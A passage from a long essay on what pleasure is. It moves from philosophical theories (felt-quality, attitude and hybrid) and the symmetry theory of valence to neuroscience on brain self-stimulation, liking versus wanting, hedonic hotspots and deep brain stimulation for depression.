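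This deals easily with Parfit's list, since people can want very different things. But a scientist who wanted to spread the pleasure of chocolate could no longer just copy the taste into somebody else's mind. That person might not like it, so the scientist would have to copy the liking as well.

Pallies collects six objections, three to each kind of theory, and arranges them so that their initials spell HONEST. The ones against felt-quality theories are:

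- Heterogeneity: pleasures don't seem to feel alike.
- Oppositeness: pleasure and displeasure are opposites, but feelings don't generally have opposites. Heathwood asks what could be the opposite of the sound of middle C on a piano.
- Normativity: pleasure seems always to benefit the person who has it, yet someone could be indifferent to a mere feeling.

The ones against attitude theories are:

- Euthyphro: people seem to want a massage because it is pleasant, while an attitude theorist has to say that it is pleasant because they want it. (The name comes from Plato's dialogue, in which Socrates asks whether the gods love what is holy because it is holy.)
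- Separateness: wanting an experience and enjoying it can apparently come apart. Aaron Smuts wept through an episode of *Scenes from a Marriage*, and he wanted the sad experience while he was having it, but he denies that any of it was pleasant.
- Togetherness: with some feelings, it is hard to imagine having them without pleasure or displeasure. Heathwood admits that this is how it seems when someone steps barefoot on a tack.

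These objections vary in strength. Pallies ranks heterogeneity first and oppositeness last. Heathwood's musical notes have no opposites, but hot and cold do, and the two ends of Kagan's scale would be opposites too. The Smuts example is also disputable, since a viewer who wants a crushing scene to continue might be enjoying it in a way that "pleasant" describes badly.

Bramble offers a different case of separateness. He thinks people constantly get slight pleasures from colours, shapes and light, and finds it absurd that they should hold hundreds of attitudes to experiences they haven't noticed. Daniel Haybron gives an unpleasant example, a whining refrigerator that sours someone's mood all day, though the person notices the noise only when it stops. But Broi sees no reason why a person must be aware of an experience to have an attitude towards it. That would follow only if attitudes were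 deliberate mental acts, and people want most things without thinking about them.

### A terrible day that is secretly wonderful

The thought behind the tack leads to a more serious difficulty for attitude theories. In *The Dilemma for Attitude Theories of Pleasure*, Pallies and Dietz describe Bob, a man with itchy, painful haemorrhoids. His employer fires him, he gets caught in freezing rain on the way home, and he stubs his toe so hard that it breaks. Then his girlfriend leaves him, and he cries himself to sleep. Twin Bob has a day that feels exactly the same, including every thought about what a fraud he is.

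Suppose that the attitude that makes experiences pleasant is not something people feel. It might be a disposition to try to make the present experience continue. Twin Bob could then have this disposition all day while Bob has the opposite one. An attitude theorist would have to conclude that Twin Bob had a wonderful day, even though it felt exactly the same as Bob's. Guy Kahane calls this hedonic inversion, and Pallies and Dietz say they cannot make sense of it.

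One reply is that a man who wanted the rain to continue would have different thoughts about it, so his day would not feel the same as Bob's. Pallies and Dietz answer that this shows only that Twin Bob is unlikely, and the objection holds as long as he is possible. Another reply appeals to differences in taste, since some people love a beer that others hate, and perhaps it tastes the same to all of them. But the person who hates it probably also feels disgust, in which case the two experiences differ as a whole.

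An attitude theorist can rule out Twin Bob by holding that wanting an experience always comes with a certain feeling, perhaps one of attraction. But this brings back the heterogeneity problem, because a feeling of attraction common to thirst, music and tragedy is as hard to find as a common feeling of pleasure. If the attitude theorist says that attraction can feel different on different occasions, a felt-quality theorist can say the same about pleasure. Pallies and Dietz conclude that attitude theorists must either accept hedonic inversion or give up their best argument against their rivals.

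One could accept Twin Bob and distrust our reactions to such a strange case, since feelings and dispositions nearly always go together in real life. But then someone who wants to increase happiness could in principle turn Bob's day into a good one by changing what he is disposed to do, while leaving his pain and despair feeling exactly as they do now. Most people who pointed to pleasure as the thing they wanted more of would not count this as a success.

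### Combining feeling and desire

Hybrid theorists think that pleasure depends on both feelings and attitudes. The obvious way to combine them is to require both, so that a pleasure must contain a distinctive feeling and also be something the person wants. Another is to say that either one is enough. By Pallies's count, each of these hybrids avoids only two of his six objections, while plain felt-quality and attitude theories each avoid three.

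He does better with dispositions. In the weaker of his theories, an experience is pleasant for someone if it feels a way that she is robustly disposed to want, for its own sake, once she notices it. This allows for unnoticed pleasures, because she would want the warmth of the sun on her back if she attended to it. It also excludes Smuts's evening in front of the television, because although Smuts may have wanted that experience, he has no general disposition to want crushing sadness outside the special setting of a film. But the feeling of a third-degree burn could still count as pleasant for somebody with unusual dispositions, so the togetherness objection still applies. The Euthyphro objection also still applies.

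Pallies therefore considers a stronger theory, according to which some feelings necessarily dispose anyone who has them to want them, and pleasures are the experiences with those feelings. He thinks one version of this theory avoids all six objections. This version requires a necessary connection between a feeling and a separate disposition, and many philosophers follow David Hume in rejecting such connections. Pallies replies that it hardly seems a coincidence that itches make people want to scratch. A functionalist, who thinks that a mental state is the state it is because of the role it plays, can avoid the conflict with Hume by treating the disposition as part of the feeling. But she can then no longer use the feeling to explain the desire, so she has trouble with the Euthyphro objection.

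The strong theory is weaker than a count of objections suggests. Its answer to the tack case is that feeling and desire are necessarily connected, but it doesn't explain why. Still, the theory suits someone who wants to point to pleasure, because it places what pleasures have in common in the experience itself, where she was pointing. It also explains why people nearly always want more pleasure.

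### Pleasure as a natural kind

Broi thinks that philosophers have reached a standstill because they rely on introspection. He accepts that people can tell whether an experience is pleasant, and which of two is more pleasant. But he doubts that they can tell how the pleasure fits into the rest of the experience. The flavour of a strawberry is a mixture of taste and smell, and people can't separate the two by paying attention. People who gradually lose their sense of smell often complain first that they can't taste their food. Similarly, an untrained listener may hear a chord without being able to pick out the notes.

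If he is right, Parfit's failure to find a common quality is weak evidence that none exists, and people who report finding one deserve no more trust. Ole Martin Moen thinks that ice cream, being loved and reading a detective story share something like a "positive buzz", while David Bain and Michael Brady start by assuming that pleasure is no such quality. Neither side can show the other its mistake. People also can't learn by introspection whether pleasure could occur without any other experience, because they can introspect only on the experiences they actually have.

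Broi complains that philosophers make up for this with doubtful assumptions about the mind. William Alston, for example, argued that pleasure can't be a separate feeling because it would distract people, and someone happily absorbed in a video game isn't distracted by how much fun she is having. But a feeling that grows slowly might never attract her attention. Bramble's account of scattered feelings has a different weakness. The feelings are too small to notice, so a person who looks for them and finds none still can't tell whether they are there.

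Broi would rather ask whether pleasure is a natural kind, a category that depends on how the world is organised and not on the interests of the people sorting it. The standard example is gold, which always has the same atomic structure, so what a chemist learns from one sample will usually hold for the next. Biological species are less uniform, and many philosophers no longer expect a kind to have a strict essence. Richard Boyd proposed that a kind can be a cluster of properties that occur together because some mechanism keeps producing them. For example, doctors recognised tuberculosis by its cough, fever and wasting long before 1882, when Robert Koch identified the bacterium that causes them, and a patient without the cough could still have the disease.

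Pleasure also has a cluster of typical features. People are conscious of it, and it seems to feel a certain way. They want it to continue, judge it favourably and seek it out again, and they usually think they have good reason to. Broi points out that most theories are built on one of these features as the essence of pleasure and then have difficulty explaining the rest. Felt-quality theorists have to explain why people want the feeling, and desire theorists why it feels like anything. Boyd's approach lets scientists look for a mechanism behind the whole cluster, probably in the brain, where the same areas seem to be involved in many different pleasures.

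This risks handing a philosophical question to people with other purposes. A neuroscientist who studies how rats respond to sugar may not care about the same thing as someone who hopes to make human lives better. Broi replies that philosophers still have a large part in the work, because the everyday notion of pleasure is subtle and important to ethics. That seems right, but it doesn't settle what to do when the scientific category differs from the everyday one.

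Classifying pleasure by its brain mechanism could easily give different results from classifying it by how it feels. Broi describes experiments in which people saw happy or angry faces too briefly to notice them, and the faces affected their later behaviour and preferences without any conscious feeling. Some neuroscientists conclude that unconscious pleasure exists. If pleasure is a brain mechanism that can run without any feeling, then a person who had pointed to her hot bath as a sample of pleasure would have to count the unfelt mechanism as pleasure too. She would do better to refuse, because she chose the bath for the feeling, and a mechanism without it is at best a cause of what she wanted.

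### If science finds two kinds, or none

People long took jade to be a single stone. In 1863 the chemist Alexis Damour showed that the name covered two similar-looking minerals with different compositions, jadeite and nephrite. Jewellers went on calling both jade. Biologists made a different choice about whales, which people had long called fish. They stopped using that word for whales and classified them as mammals.

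The same could happen with pleasure. Suppose researchers discovered that one mechanism produces the pleasures of food and warmth, and an unrelated one produces the pleasures of music and friendship. Someone who had pointed to all four would have to decide whether to keep both kinds, and she could not settle the question by looking at her samples. If she kept both, she would need to decide how much weight to give each, as a government does when it adds life satisfaction to good moods. If she kept only the kind that was easier to produce, people might end up well fed but without friends.

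Such a discovery could also change the philosophical argument. Neuroscientists distinguish liking a reward, which is the pleasure taken in it, from wanting it, which is the motivation to get it. In addiction, people can want something intensely without enjoying it. Broi suggests that much of the intuitive support for desire theories may come from wanting. If so, those theories would lose that support if only liking turned out to be pleasure.

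Finding no kind at all would be more disturbing. Broi thinks it might be a reason to stop talking about pleasure, and that it would cast doubt on hedonism and classical utilitarianism. Philosophers might then look for real kinds that overlap with pleasure and explain why pleasure had seemed to be one.

This may be too drastic. Weeds aren't a natural kind, yet gardeners still manage to pull them up. People who stopped believing that pleasure has a single nature could still provide more hot baths and more time with friends, and the people they helped would be just as pleased. But they couldn't learn about unfamiliar cases from the samples. A botanist can't settle whether a newly discovered plant is a weed in the way a chemist can settle whether a liquid from another planet is water. If pleasure isn't a natural kind either, nobody could discover whether an octopus has the pleasure that people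 have in a hot bath, or whether a new drug produces more of it, and people would have to decide how far to extend the word.

### Valence as symmetry

In 2015, Michael Johnson hoped for an exact mathematical definition of pleasure. He believes pleasure is a real kind of thing, far more general than a mechanism in human brains. He set out his view in a short 2016 book, *Principia Qualia*, which inspired the founding of the Qualia Research Institute (QRI) two years later, according to QRI's *PrincipiaQualia*. QRI calls part of this view valence realism, which Closer to Truth's *QRI's State-Space, Qualia Formalism, Valence Realism* defines as the belief that valence is "a real and well-defined property of conscious states".

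Johnson admits that valence looks very untidy in the human brain, where different circuits handle wanting, liking and learning, but he thinks the untidiness comes from the brain and that valence itself is simple. Similarly, the temperature in a city varies in complicated ways with the wind, the traffic and the height of the buildings, but a thermometer still measures one thing. If valence is like this, we should be able to measure it in an octopus or a machine, provided that these are conscious.

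Johnson's case for symmetry assumes that some mathematical object exactly describes each moment of experience, and that important features of the experience should correspond to equally important features of the object. He thinks valence is simple, matters a great deal and affects an experience as a whole, so he looks for a mathematical property that is also simple, important and true of the whole object. Symmetry fits, but the argument is only suggestive, because other properties fit too. The object's overall size, for example, would also be simple and apply to the whole of it. QRI's *The Symmetry Theory of Valence 2020 Overview* (2020) calls Johnson's case a "skeleton of an argument".

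In mathematics, a symmetry is an operation that leaves an object looking the same. A square has eight: four rotations (counting the one that does nothing) and four reflections. A rectangle with unequal sides has four, so by this simple measure the square is twice as symmetrical. Johnson hypothesizes that the object that describes a blissful moment has more symmetry, by some measure of this general kind, than the object that describes a miserable one. QRI's *Symmetry Theory of Valence* presents this as an exact law of nature that covers every conscious system. As informal support, QRI mentions that people like symmetrical faces and buildings, and that musical harmony involves symmetry over time.

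To apply the law, a researcher would need a function *C* that turns brain recordings into the right mathematical object, and an interpreter *I* that reads the features of the experience from that object. QRI acknowledges that infinitely many other pairs would give the same readings from different objects. This is a serious problem because changing the description can alter the symmetry. A circle has infinitely many symmetries, but doubling its horizontal scale turns it into an ellipse, which has only four, even though the two drawings contain the same information.

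QRI proposes choosing the function *C* with the shortest description, or hoping that the right physical theory will make translation unnecessary. But scientists would first have to know which physical stuff consciousness depends on and where one mind ends and another begins. Until they do, nobody can calculate the symmetry of an actual experience or use the law to make a definite prediction about a particular person.

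Johnson and his colleagues have therefore used a substitute. The neuroscientist Selen Atasoy developed a way to break brain scans down into the brain's natural patterns of vibration, much as a musician might work out which piano keys produced a chord. QRI's method compares these patterns in pairs and adds up how much they harmonise or clash. People should feel better when there is more harmony. The group's co-founder Andrés Gómez Emilsson more boldly predicts that a person should feel good if experimenters suppressed the brain's pleasure centres and imposed harmonious activity by other means, but not if they stimulated the pleasure centres and prevented the harmony.

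That would be an impressive result, but no experiment published up to 2026 appears to have produced it. When critics asked for evidence in 2021, Johnson said that his group had no peer-reviewed results yet and hoped to have something under review within six months. One critic, a doctoral student in neuroscience, suggested scanning people while they suffered and while they felt peaceful, then comparing the harmony scores. Johnson replied that brain imaging is messy and that the group was short of money. In 2023, after leaving QRI, he published a shorter version of the theory with new proposals for testing it.

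Gómez Emilsson's best evidence comes from an EEG study of Buddhist meditators in states of deep absorption, which practitioners describe as blissful. The recordings show smooth, repeating waves. This fits the theory, but the meditators were also sitting still and focusing their attention narrowly, and either could have made the waves more regular. Epileptic seizures also produce very regular waves, and they usually feel bad. Gómez Emilsson answers that the meditators' waves had a harmonic structure that ordinary seizures lack. He may be right, but he would need to define harmonic structure before seeing the recordings and then test whether it predicts how people feel.

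In *A Review of Principia Qualia*, Jessica Taylor accepts that valence realism is worth investigating but objects strongly to the symmetry proposal. She thinks Johnson jumps from physics to feelings without explaining the chemistry, neuroscience and psychology in between. She argues that if physical symmetry stands in for the symmetry of experience, a uniform rock should be very happy. QRI can reply that only the symmetry of a conscious experience counts, and that a rock has no such experience. This is a good answer in principle, but it depends on a theory of which things are conscious, and QRI doesn't yet have one.

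Taylor also thinks symmetry would be a bad thing to maximise, because what she values in life is closer to complexity. Johnson had noticed a related problem. According to integrated information theory, which assigns physical systems a number for how conscious they are, that number falls very quickly as symmetry increases. A mind pushed towards perfect symmetry might therefore stop having experiences before reaching it. Johnson replied to Taylor that he had moved away from hedonistic utilitarianism and that his aim was knowledge. He added that symmetry often appears at several scales at once, which might help connect the physics with the psychology.

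Valence realism doesn't depend on the symmetry proposal. Chemists were right that water had a definite composition even while they had the composition wrong. John Dalton believed that a particle of water contained one atom of hydrogen and one of oxygen, and other chemists could correct him because they had water to experiment on. Researchers who study pleasure have only people's reports of it and recordings of their brain activity.

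## Finding the state in the brain and raising it

Reports and recordings can show which brain activity accompanies pleasure, but not which activity produces it. To find that out, researchers have to change the brain and see whether the person feels better. They first tried this on a large scale in the 1950s, when they put electrodes deep into the brains of rats and then of psychiatric patients. If happiness is a state that scientists can locate and raise, this looked like the quickest way to do it.

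### Rats and people who stimulated themselves

The psychologist James Olds made the discovery by accident. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999), he had put a rat in an open field and was using a hand-held button to send quarter-second bursts of current into its brain. He noticed that the rat kept going back to where it had received the last burst. *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reported that when rats could switch on the current themselves by pressing a lever, many pressed it again and again. X-rays suggested that the first rat's electrode was in or close to the septal area, a region near the middle of the forebrain, though *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* notes that nobody confirmed this definitively.

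Olds soon called such places "pleasure centers". It was a natural conclusion, since rats usually work for things people enjoy, like sugar and sex, and a hungry rat would often ignore food in favour of the current. Other places seemed to have the opposite effect. In an early survey of 76 points in the rat brain, stimulation made the animals come back for more at 36 and avoid the current at 11.

Later experimenters found that some rats preferred the lever to food even when they starved as a result. *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* claims to have refuted the idea behind this well-known story. Its rats received continuous stimulation of the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of fibres that rats press especially hard to stimulate, for up to six weeks. They lost weight at first but later regained it. But these rats had no lever, so the result shows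 only that the current itself doesn't stop a rat from eating. A rat that has to choose between pressing and eating might still neglect food.

A rat that presses a lever thousands of times may not be enjoying itself, just as a man may check his phone every few minutes all evening and enjoy almost nothing he finds there. Rats can't explain why they press, so the next step was to ask people.

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans, had electrodes implanted in institutionalized patients with epilepsy, schizophrenia, depression and other severe conditions, according to Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain*. *When "altering brain function" becomes "mind control"* describes a 1963 experiment in which his group gave a 35-year-old man a lever and a button connected to electrodes in eight brain structures. The researchers had labelled each electrode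 "rewarding" or "aversive", and kept changing which one the man controlled.

Another of Heath's patients, known as B-19, pressed his button up to 1,500 times in three hours and protested when the researchers took it away. He reported pleasure, warmth and a strong sexual urge. But frequent pressing alone doesn't show that an electrode has reached a pleasure centre. Heath's paper *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963) describes a patient who pressed one button more than any other, although it made him irritable and other electrodes felt better. He explained that the current brought him close to recalling a memory, and he kept pressing to try to retrieve it.

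Berridge and Kringelbach (2015), in *Pleasure systems in the brain*, re-examined the old records and concluded that most of these electrodes produced an urge for more without much pleasure. Olds also came to have doubts. In his last publication, in 1977, he wrote that it was still an open question whether the various rewards shared anything of the kind the word "pleasure" implies.

The records don't rule out pleasure. Surgeons also tried septal stimulation for severe pain, and *The Medial Septum as a Potential Target for Treating Brain Disorders* reports mixed results. Only one of Gol's six patients got satisfactory relief. Twelve of Schvarcz's nineteen got partial relief, and stronger currents gave a feeling of well-being and relaxation, but another surgeon reported flushing and nausea. Heath said in 1964 that he had produced sexual arousal in 54 patients. According to *Bilateral cortical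 representation of orgasmic ecstasy localized by depth electrodes*, none of them reached orgasm, and researchers still disagree about whether such stimulation gives pleasure or only craving. It probably gave some patients both, but how often a patient pressed the button didn't show how much pleasure he felt.

### Liking and wanting

By the 1980s most neuroscientists thought they knew why the electrodes worked. Stimulation at the best sites releases dopamine, a chemical messenger that cells in the midbrain send to the nucleus accumbens (a small structure deep in the front of the brain) and several other areas. Roy Wise had proposed that dopamine turns sensations into pleasure. He found that animals given a drug that blocked dopamine gradually stopped working for food, as they do when the food stops coming.

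In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018), the Michigan neuroscientist Kent Berridge admits that Wise's evidence had mostly convinced him until his own laboratory tested the idea. He needed a measure of pleasure that didn't depend on how hard an animal would work, and he found one in the faces animals make when they taste something. A newborn baby relaxes its mouth and licks its lips at a sweet taste, and gapes and shakes its head at a bitter one. Apes and rats do much the same.

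Murata and Berridge (2026), in *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, show how researchers score these reactions. A tube delivers a millilitre of sugar water into the rat's mouth over one minute, so the rat gets the sugar without doing anything. A camera films its mouth at thirty frames a second, and a scorer goes through the recording frame by frame. Rhythmic tongue movements, sideways tongue movements and paw licking count as liking. Gapes, head shakes and chin rubs count as disgust. The scorer groups the more frequent movements into bins so they don't outweigh the rare ones.

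Using this measure, Berridge's laboratory found that drugs that disrupted dopamine did not reduce liking. The researchers then destroyed nearly all of some rats' dopamine cells, leaving about 1 per cent of the normal amount of dopamine. These rats no longer wanted to eat, but they reacted to sugar water on their tongues exactly as before. Stimulating the lateral hypothalamus, one of the classic sites for self-stimulation, made rats eat at least four times as much as usual, but they liked sugar no more than before, and some gaped at it as if it were bitter.

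Berridge concluded that the brain produces liking and wanting by separate mechanisms, and that dopamine is part of the mechanism for wanting. He uses "wanting" to mean a pull towards a reward, often set off by a related sight or smell, as distinct from a considered desire. A smoker who has decided to give up may still feel this pull when a stranger lights a cigarette.

We may learn nothing from a rat's face about how the rat feels. The basic circuit for these expressions is in the brainstem, and rats still make the positive ones after the whole forebrain is removed. But Berridge and Kringelbach argue that in an intact animal the forebrain controls the expressions. A rat shows less liking for the same sugar when it is full, and stops liking a taste it has learned to associate with illness. This makes the reactions a good measure of how the rat's brain evaluates the taste, but it leaves open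 whether the rat feels anything. Berridge accepts this, and puts "liking" in quotation marks when he means only the reaction.

Later evidence came from people, who could report their feelings. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, find sweet tastes as pleasant as other people do. Drugs that reduce the effects of dopamine make people want cocaine less but don't make it less pleasurable. L-DOPA, a medicine that raises dopamine, doesn't increase people's ratings of pleasure. When amphetamine releases dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, the size of the surge is a poor guide to how much people like the drug but a much better one to how much they want more of it.

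At least 15 per cent of Parkinson's patients who take newer drugs that act directly on dopamine receptors develop compulsions to gamble, shop, look for sex or pursue a hobby. Berridge reports that these patients don't seem to enjoy the activities any more than before. The compulsions usually fade when doctors lower the dose.

Cocaine is still a puzzle, because it raises dopamine and most people who take it say it feels wonderful. Berridge and Kringelbach suggest that cocaine may also make the brain release its own opioids, chemicals related to morphine, and that these produce the pleasure. Alternatively, people may mistake intense wanting for pleasure, because everything around them suddenly seems attractive. If they can make that mistake, their reports of pleasure are less reliable than researchers looking for happiness in the brain assume.

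Requejo-Mendoza, Arias-Montaño and Gutierrez (2025), in *Nucleus accumbens D2-expressing neurons*, found another case where animals' willingness to work for stimulation did not match their preference for a pleasant taste. They used light to activate one group of cells in the nucleus accumbens. The animals stimulated themselves more, but at some frequencies their preference for sugar water fell. The stimulation also disrupted their licking, so they may have liked the sugar as much as before but had trouble drinking it.

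Dopamine was therefore the wrong target for making people happier, although it was the obvious one. Raising it would probably have made people chase things more eagerly without enjoying them any more than before. Yet the evidence for trying this in 1985 was excellent. Animals worked for dopamine, drugs that people enjoy release it, and animals without it lost interest in food.

This also weakens Gilbert's and Pearce's arguments for a single state, since both appealed to the dopamine system. They may have found something that rewards share, but it could easily be the motivation to seek those rewards.

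### Hedonic hotspots

To find out what does produce liking, Berridge's group injected tiny amounts of drugs into different parts of rats' brains and scored their reactions to sugar. Berridge and Kringelbach call the places where this worked hedonic hotspots, and estimate that each is about a cubic millimetre. The hotspot in the nucleus accumbens fills about a tenth of it. Others lie in the brainstem, in two parts of the cortex, and in the ventral pallidum, to which the accumbens sends many of its fibres. A human hotspot might fill a cubic centimetre, but that figure comes only from scaling up the rat's brain.

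Whether an injection increases liking depends on both where it goes and which chemical it contains. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* describes an experiment in which Peciña and Berridge injected an opioid drug into many places in the medial shell, the inner part of the accumbens. In the hotspot, the drug tripled rats' liking for sugar. It reduced liking in a "coldspot" towards the back and made no difference to liking elsewhere. But rats ate two to eight times as much as usual wherever in the shell the drug went, so an experimenter who measured only eating would have missed the hotspot. Dopamine injected into the hotspot also increases eating, but not liking.

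The hotspots also seem to depend on each other. Blocking opioids in the pallidum stops an opioid drug in the accumbens hotspot from working, and the reverse is also true. The pallidum hotspot is the only known place where damage abolishes normal liking for sweetness. Rats without it gape at sugar as if it were disgusting.

But experiments with damage can mislead, even when the machine is simple and well understood. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording (2017) applied the usual methods of neuroscience to a simulation of an old computer chip. They disabled its transistors one at a time and found that disabling some of them stopped Donkey Kong but no other game. Those transistors did some general job that this game happened to need, so it would be wrong to call them a Donkey Kong centre. The evidence on the pallidum is better because stimulating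 the hotspot increases liking as well.

Murata and Berridge reported a further hotspot in 2026, in the inner front part of the olfactory tubercle, which receives signals about smell. They gave thirteen rats a weak sugar solution. An opioid drug injected into the hotspot raised liking to 173 per cent of its normal level, and two drugs that act on other chemical systems raised it to 183 and 198 per cent. In a second group, they injected the opioid drug a millimetre or two to the side, and liking fell to 61 per cent.

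The rats made no liking reactions before the sugar arrived, which suggests that a hotspot amplifies pleasure that something else has started. This fits Kagan's comparison of pleasure with loudness better than Bramble's idea of a separate feeling. But rats also come to prefer a place where experimenters have stimulated their accumbens hotspot, so the drug may give them pleasure even without a taste that would make them lick their lips.

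Murata and Berridge also looked for signs that stimulating the new hotspot activated the others. Two of them seemed more active than in rats given an inert injection. But the researchers checked 22 brain regions, and neither increase was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. The older blocking experiments are better evidence that the hotspots form a network.

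This is the best evidence so far that something in the brain produces pleasure, not just motivation. But nearly all of it concerns how rats react to sweetness, and nobody has yet shown that the same hotspots increase a person's enjoyment of music or a friend's company.

### What brain scans add

Most human evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks the flow of oxygen-rich blood to active parts of the brain. Berridge and Kringelbach say that food, sex, music, drugs and the sight of a loved one produce surprisingly similar patterns of brain activity. All tend to involve the nucleus accumbens and the orbitofrontal cortex, which is just above the eyes. One part of the orbitofrontal cortex follows pleasure especially closely. Its response to a food falls as people eat their fill of it and enjoy it less, even though the taste stays the same.

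But people can apparently lose this area and still feel pleasure. Surgeons lobotomised thousands of patients in the mid-twentieth century, removing or disconnecting most of the prefrontal lobe, and the patients seemed to keep most of their capacity for pleasure. One man lost even more of his cortex to disease, including the orbitofrontal area, and still told researchers that he had "a strong feeling of happiness" about playing games with them. Some children born with almost no cortex smile and giggle when people play with them. The man's report is stronger evidence, because the children's laughter might not involve any feeling.

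The orbitofrontal cortex may therefore register pleasure without causing it, just as a speedometer shows a car's speed but moving the needle by hand doesn't make the car go faster. Someone could use it to measure pleasure but should probably look elsewhere for a way to increase it.

In the last fifteen years researchers have also looked for patterns of activity spread over many points in the brain. Junichi Chikazoe and colleagues (2014), in *Population Coding of Affect across Stimuli, Modalities and Individuals*, scanned sixteen people while they looked at 128 pictures and again while they tasted various liquids. They tested whether experiences that a person found equally pleasant produced similar patterns. In some areas this was true only among pictures or only among tastes, but in the orbitofrontal cortex the pattern for a picture also resembled the pattern for an equally pleasant taste.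 This was also the only area where patterns from some people helped to predict how pleasant others had found an experience, though only modestly better than chance.

Philip Kragel and colleagues (2023) combined scans from many studies in *A Mesocorticolimbic Signature of Pleasure in the Human Brain*. They trained a computer to pick out a pattern of brain activity that distinguished pleasure from other states. In people whose scans were not used in the training, the pattern responded to pleasures as different as tastes and humour. It was strongest in areas where the gene for one type of opioid receptor is most active, and naloxone, a drug that blocks opioids, weakened it. These opioid findings connect the human scans with the rat experiments, but the weakened pattern does not show how much naloxone reduced the pleasure people felt.

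Kristen Lindquist and colleagues (2016) reached a less encouraging conclusion in *The Brain Basis of Positive and Negative Affect*. They pooled 397 imaging studies with 6,827 participants to test whether good and bad feelings lie at opposite ends of one brain system, depend on two separate systems, or use the same general-purpose regions. They found little evidence for the first two possibilities. Most regions that were active when people felt good were also active when they felt bad, and none seemed to be specific to positive feeling.

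### Barrett's view and the replies to it

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, one of Lindquist's co-authors, thinks that an emotion such as happiness has no brain circuit of its own. On her view, called constructionism, the brain puts each emotion together from general ingredients, which include sensations from the body and concepts people learn from their culture. A woman's happiness at her daughter's wedding and her happiness in a hot bath might then have little in common in the brain, though she would call them both happiness.

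Berridge disagrees, mainly because he thinks this makes emotions too intellectual. He reports Barrett's claim that a growling dog almost certainly isn't angry, because dogs lack the concept of anger. He thinks emotional reactions evolved long before language and can occur without anyone noticing them. In the experiments with faces shown too briefly to notice, thirsty people who had seen happy faces later poured more of a fruit drink, drank more and offered to pay more for it than those who had seen neutral faces. Angry faces had the opposite effect. Neither kind changed how people rated their moods.

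This is good evidence that an emotional reaction can occur without a concept or a feeling, though it doesn't help much in finding a pleasure that people feel. Berridge also points out that introspection can distort feelings, and that people often report what they think they ought to feel. That is a reason to check reports against other evidence, but it hardly justifies calling someone happy who sincerely denies it.

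The two sides are closer on pleasure than on happiness. Barrett treats pleasantness and unpleasantness as basic ingredients of emotion, so she does not deny that valence is real. The dispute is over whether the brain has special machinery for it, and the results from Lindquist's group may be weaker evidence on this than they seem. Pooling studies shows which regions tend to be active, but not the finer pattern of activity inside a region. The same region could be active during both pleasant and unpleasant experiences, with a different pattern for each. Chikazoe and Kragel tried to read those patterns.

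Some of Berridge's own experiments support Barrett's side. His laboratory injected a drug that quiets cells at different points along the rat's accumbens. Near the front, it made rats eat far more than usual, and near the back it made them leap, bite and try to bury imaginary threats. In a dark, quiet room that smelled of home, the area that produced eating spread towards the back. Under bright lights and loud rock music, the area that produced fear spread across almost the whole accumbens. At many points in between, the same drug caused desire in one room and dread in the other. The drug changed motivation, not liking, but the

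results show that location alone may not determine whether the effects are good or bad.

Pleasure could therefore be a real and widely shared pattern even if no part of the brain is reserved for it. That would make it harder to increase, because an electrode changes a whole patch of tissue at once, and producing a pattern would require changing some cells without changing their neighbours.

### Raising mood with electrodes

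Surgeons have nonetheless tried to raise people's moods this way, nearly always in patients with severe depression that no other treatment has helped. *Dopamine and Beyond* calls a rat working for stimulation the mirror image of depression, because the rat pursues its reward tirelessly while a depressed person struggles to pursue anything. This comparison of motivation led some doctors to stimulate the medial forebrain bundle in depressed patients too.

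The modern work began when Helen Mayberg and colleagues (2005) implanted electrodes in six patients, in a part of the cortex that is overactive in some depressed people. Some of the patients described a sudden calm or lightness in the operating theatre, and four had improved greatly six months later. Paul Holtzheimer and colleagues (2017) then implanted electrodes in the same area in 90 patients, but for six months switched on the current in only two thirds of them. The results were disappointing, as 20 per cent of the patients with current improved enough to count as responders, compared with 17 per cent of those without it.

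After that all the patients received current, and after two years about half had responded. Stimulation may work slowly, doctors may need time to find the right settings, or some of these patients might have improved anyway. In a Dutch trial, Isidoor Bergfeld and colleagues (2016) tried to separate these possibilities. They spent up to a year adjusting the stimulation for each of 25 patients, and ten responded. Sixteen patients then went through periods with the current on and off, without being told which was which, and they were clearly more depressed when it was off. This is better evidence of a real effect, although a patient whose symptoms returned quickly could probably guess that the current was off.

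Later researchers have tried to adapt the treatment to the patient. Katherine Scangos and colleagues (2021) first looked for a signal in one woman's brain that appeared when her symptoms were bad. They then implanted a device that detected the signal and responded with a few seconds of stimulation at another site, a method called closed-loop stimulation. Her depression lifted within months, and she said that during the early tests she had laughed spontaneously for the first time in years. But she was only one patient, and she knew she was receiving a new treatment.

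In 2025 doctors in Shanghai and the Cambridge psychiatrist Valerie Voon reported a trial in which 26 patients had electrodes placed in the nucleus accumbens and a neighbouring structure. Thirteen improved substantially, and nine of these had few symptoms left. This is encouraging because other treatments had failed these patients, but the main results came from patients who knew the current was on. TRANSCEND, a larger blinded trial of the target that Mayberg chose, began in the United States in 2024.

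Even a clear success in these trials would not show that doctors can produce happiness. Researchers usually measure depression with a scale such as the Hamilton, which adds up points for symptoms such as low mood, guilt, thoughts of suicide, poor sleep and loss of appetite. A patient whose score falls from 24 to 12 counts as a responder, though she is still depressed. A score of zero does not distinguish a patient who is delighted with her life from one who simply has no symptoms.

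The treatment might also work by restoring wanting. Berridge notes that many people with schizophrenia or Parkinson's disease, and possibly some with depression, enjoy ice cream as much as anyone once it is in their mouths but can't bring themselves to pursue pleasures like this, so their difficulty may be with motivation. He describes a man in Germany who, when doctors first switched on the electrode in his accumbens, remarked that he had never visited Cologne Cathedral and planned to see it soon, and who went the next day. This is a wonderful result for someone who has been unable to get out of bed, and he may well have enjoyed the cathedral, but the current seems to have given him the urge to go. Another patient, with an electrode elsewhere, became impossible to interrupt and fell in love with two neurologists.

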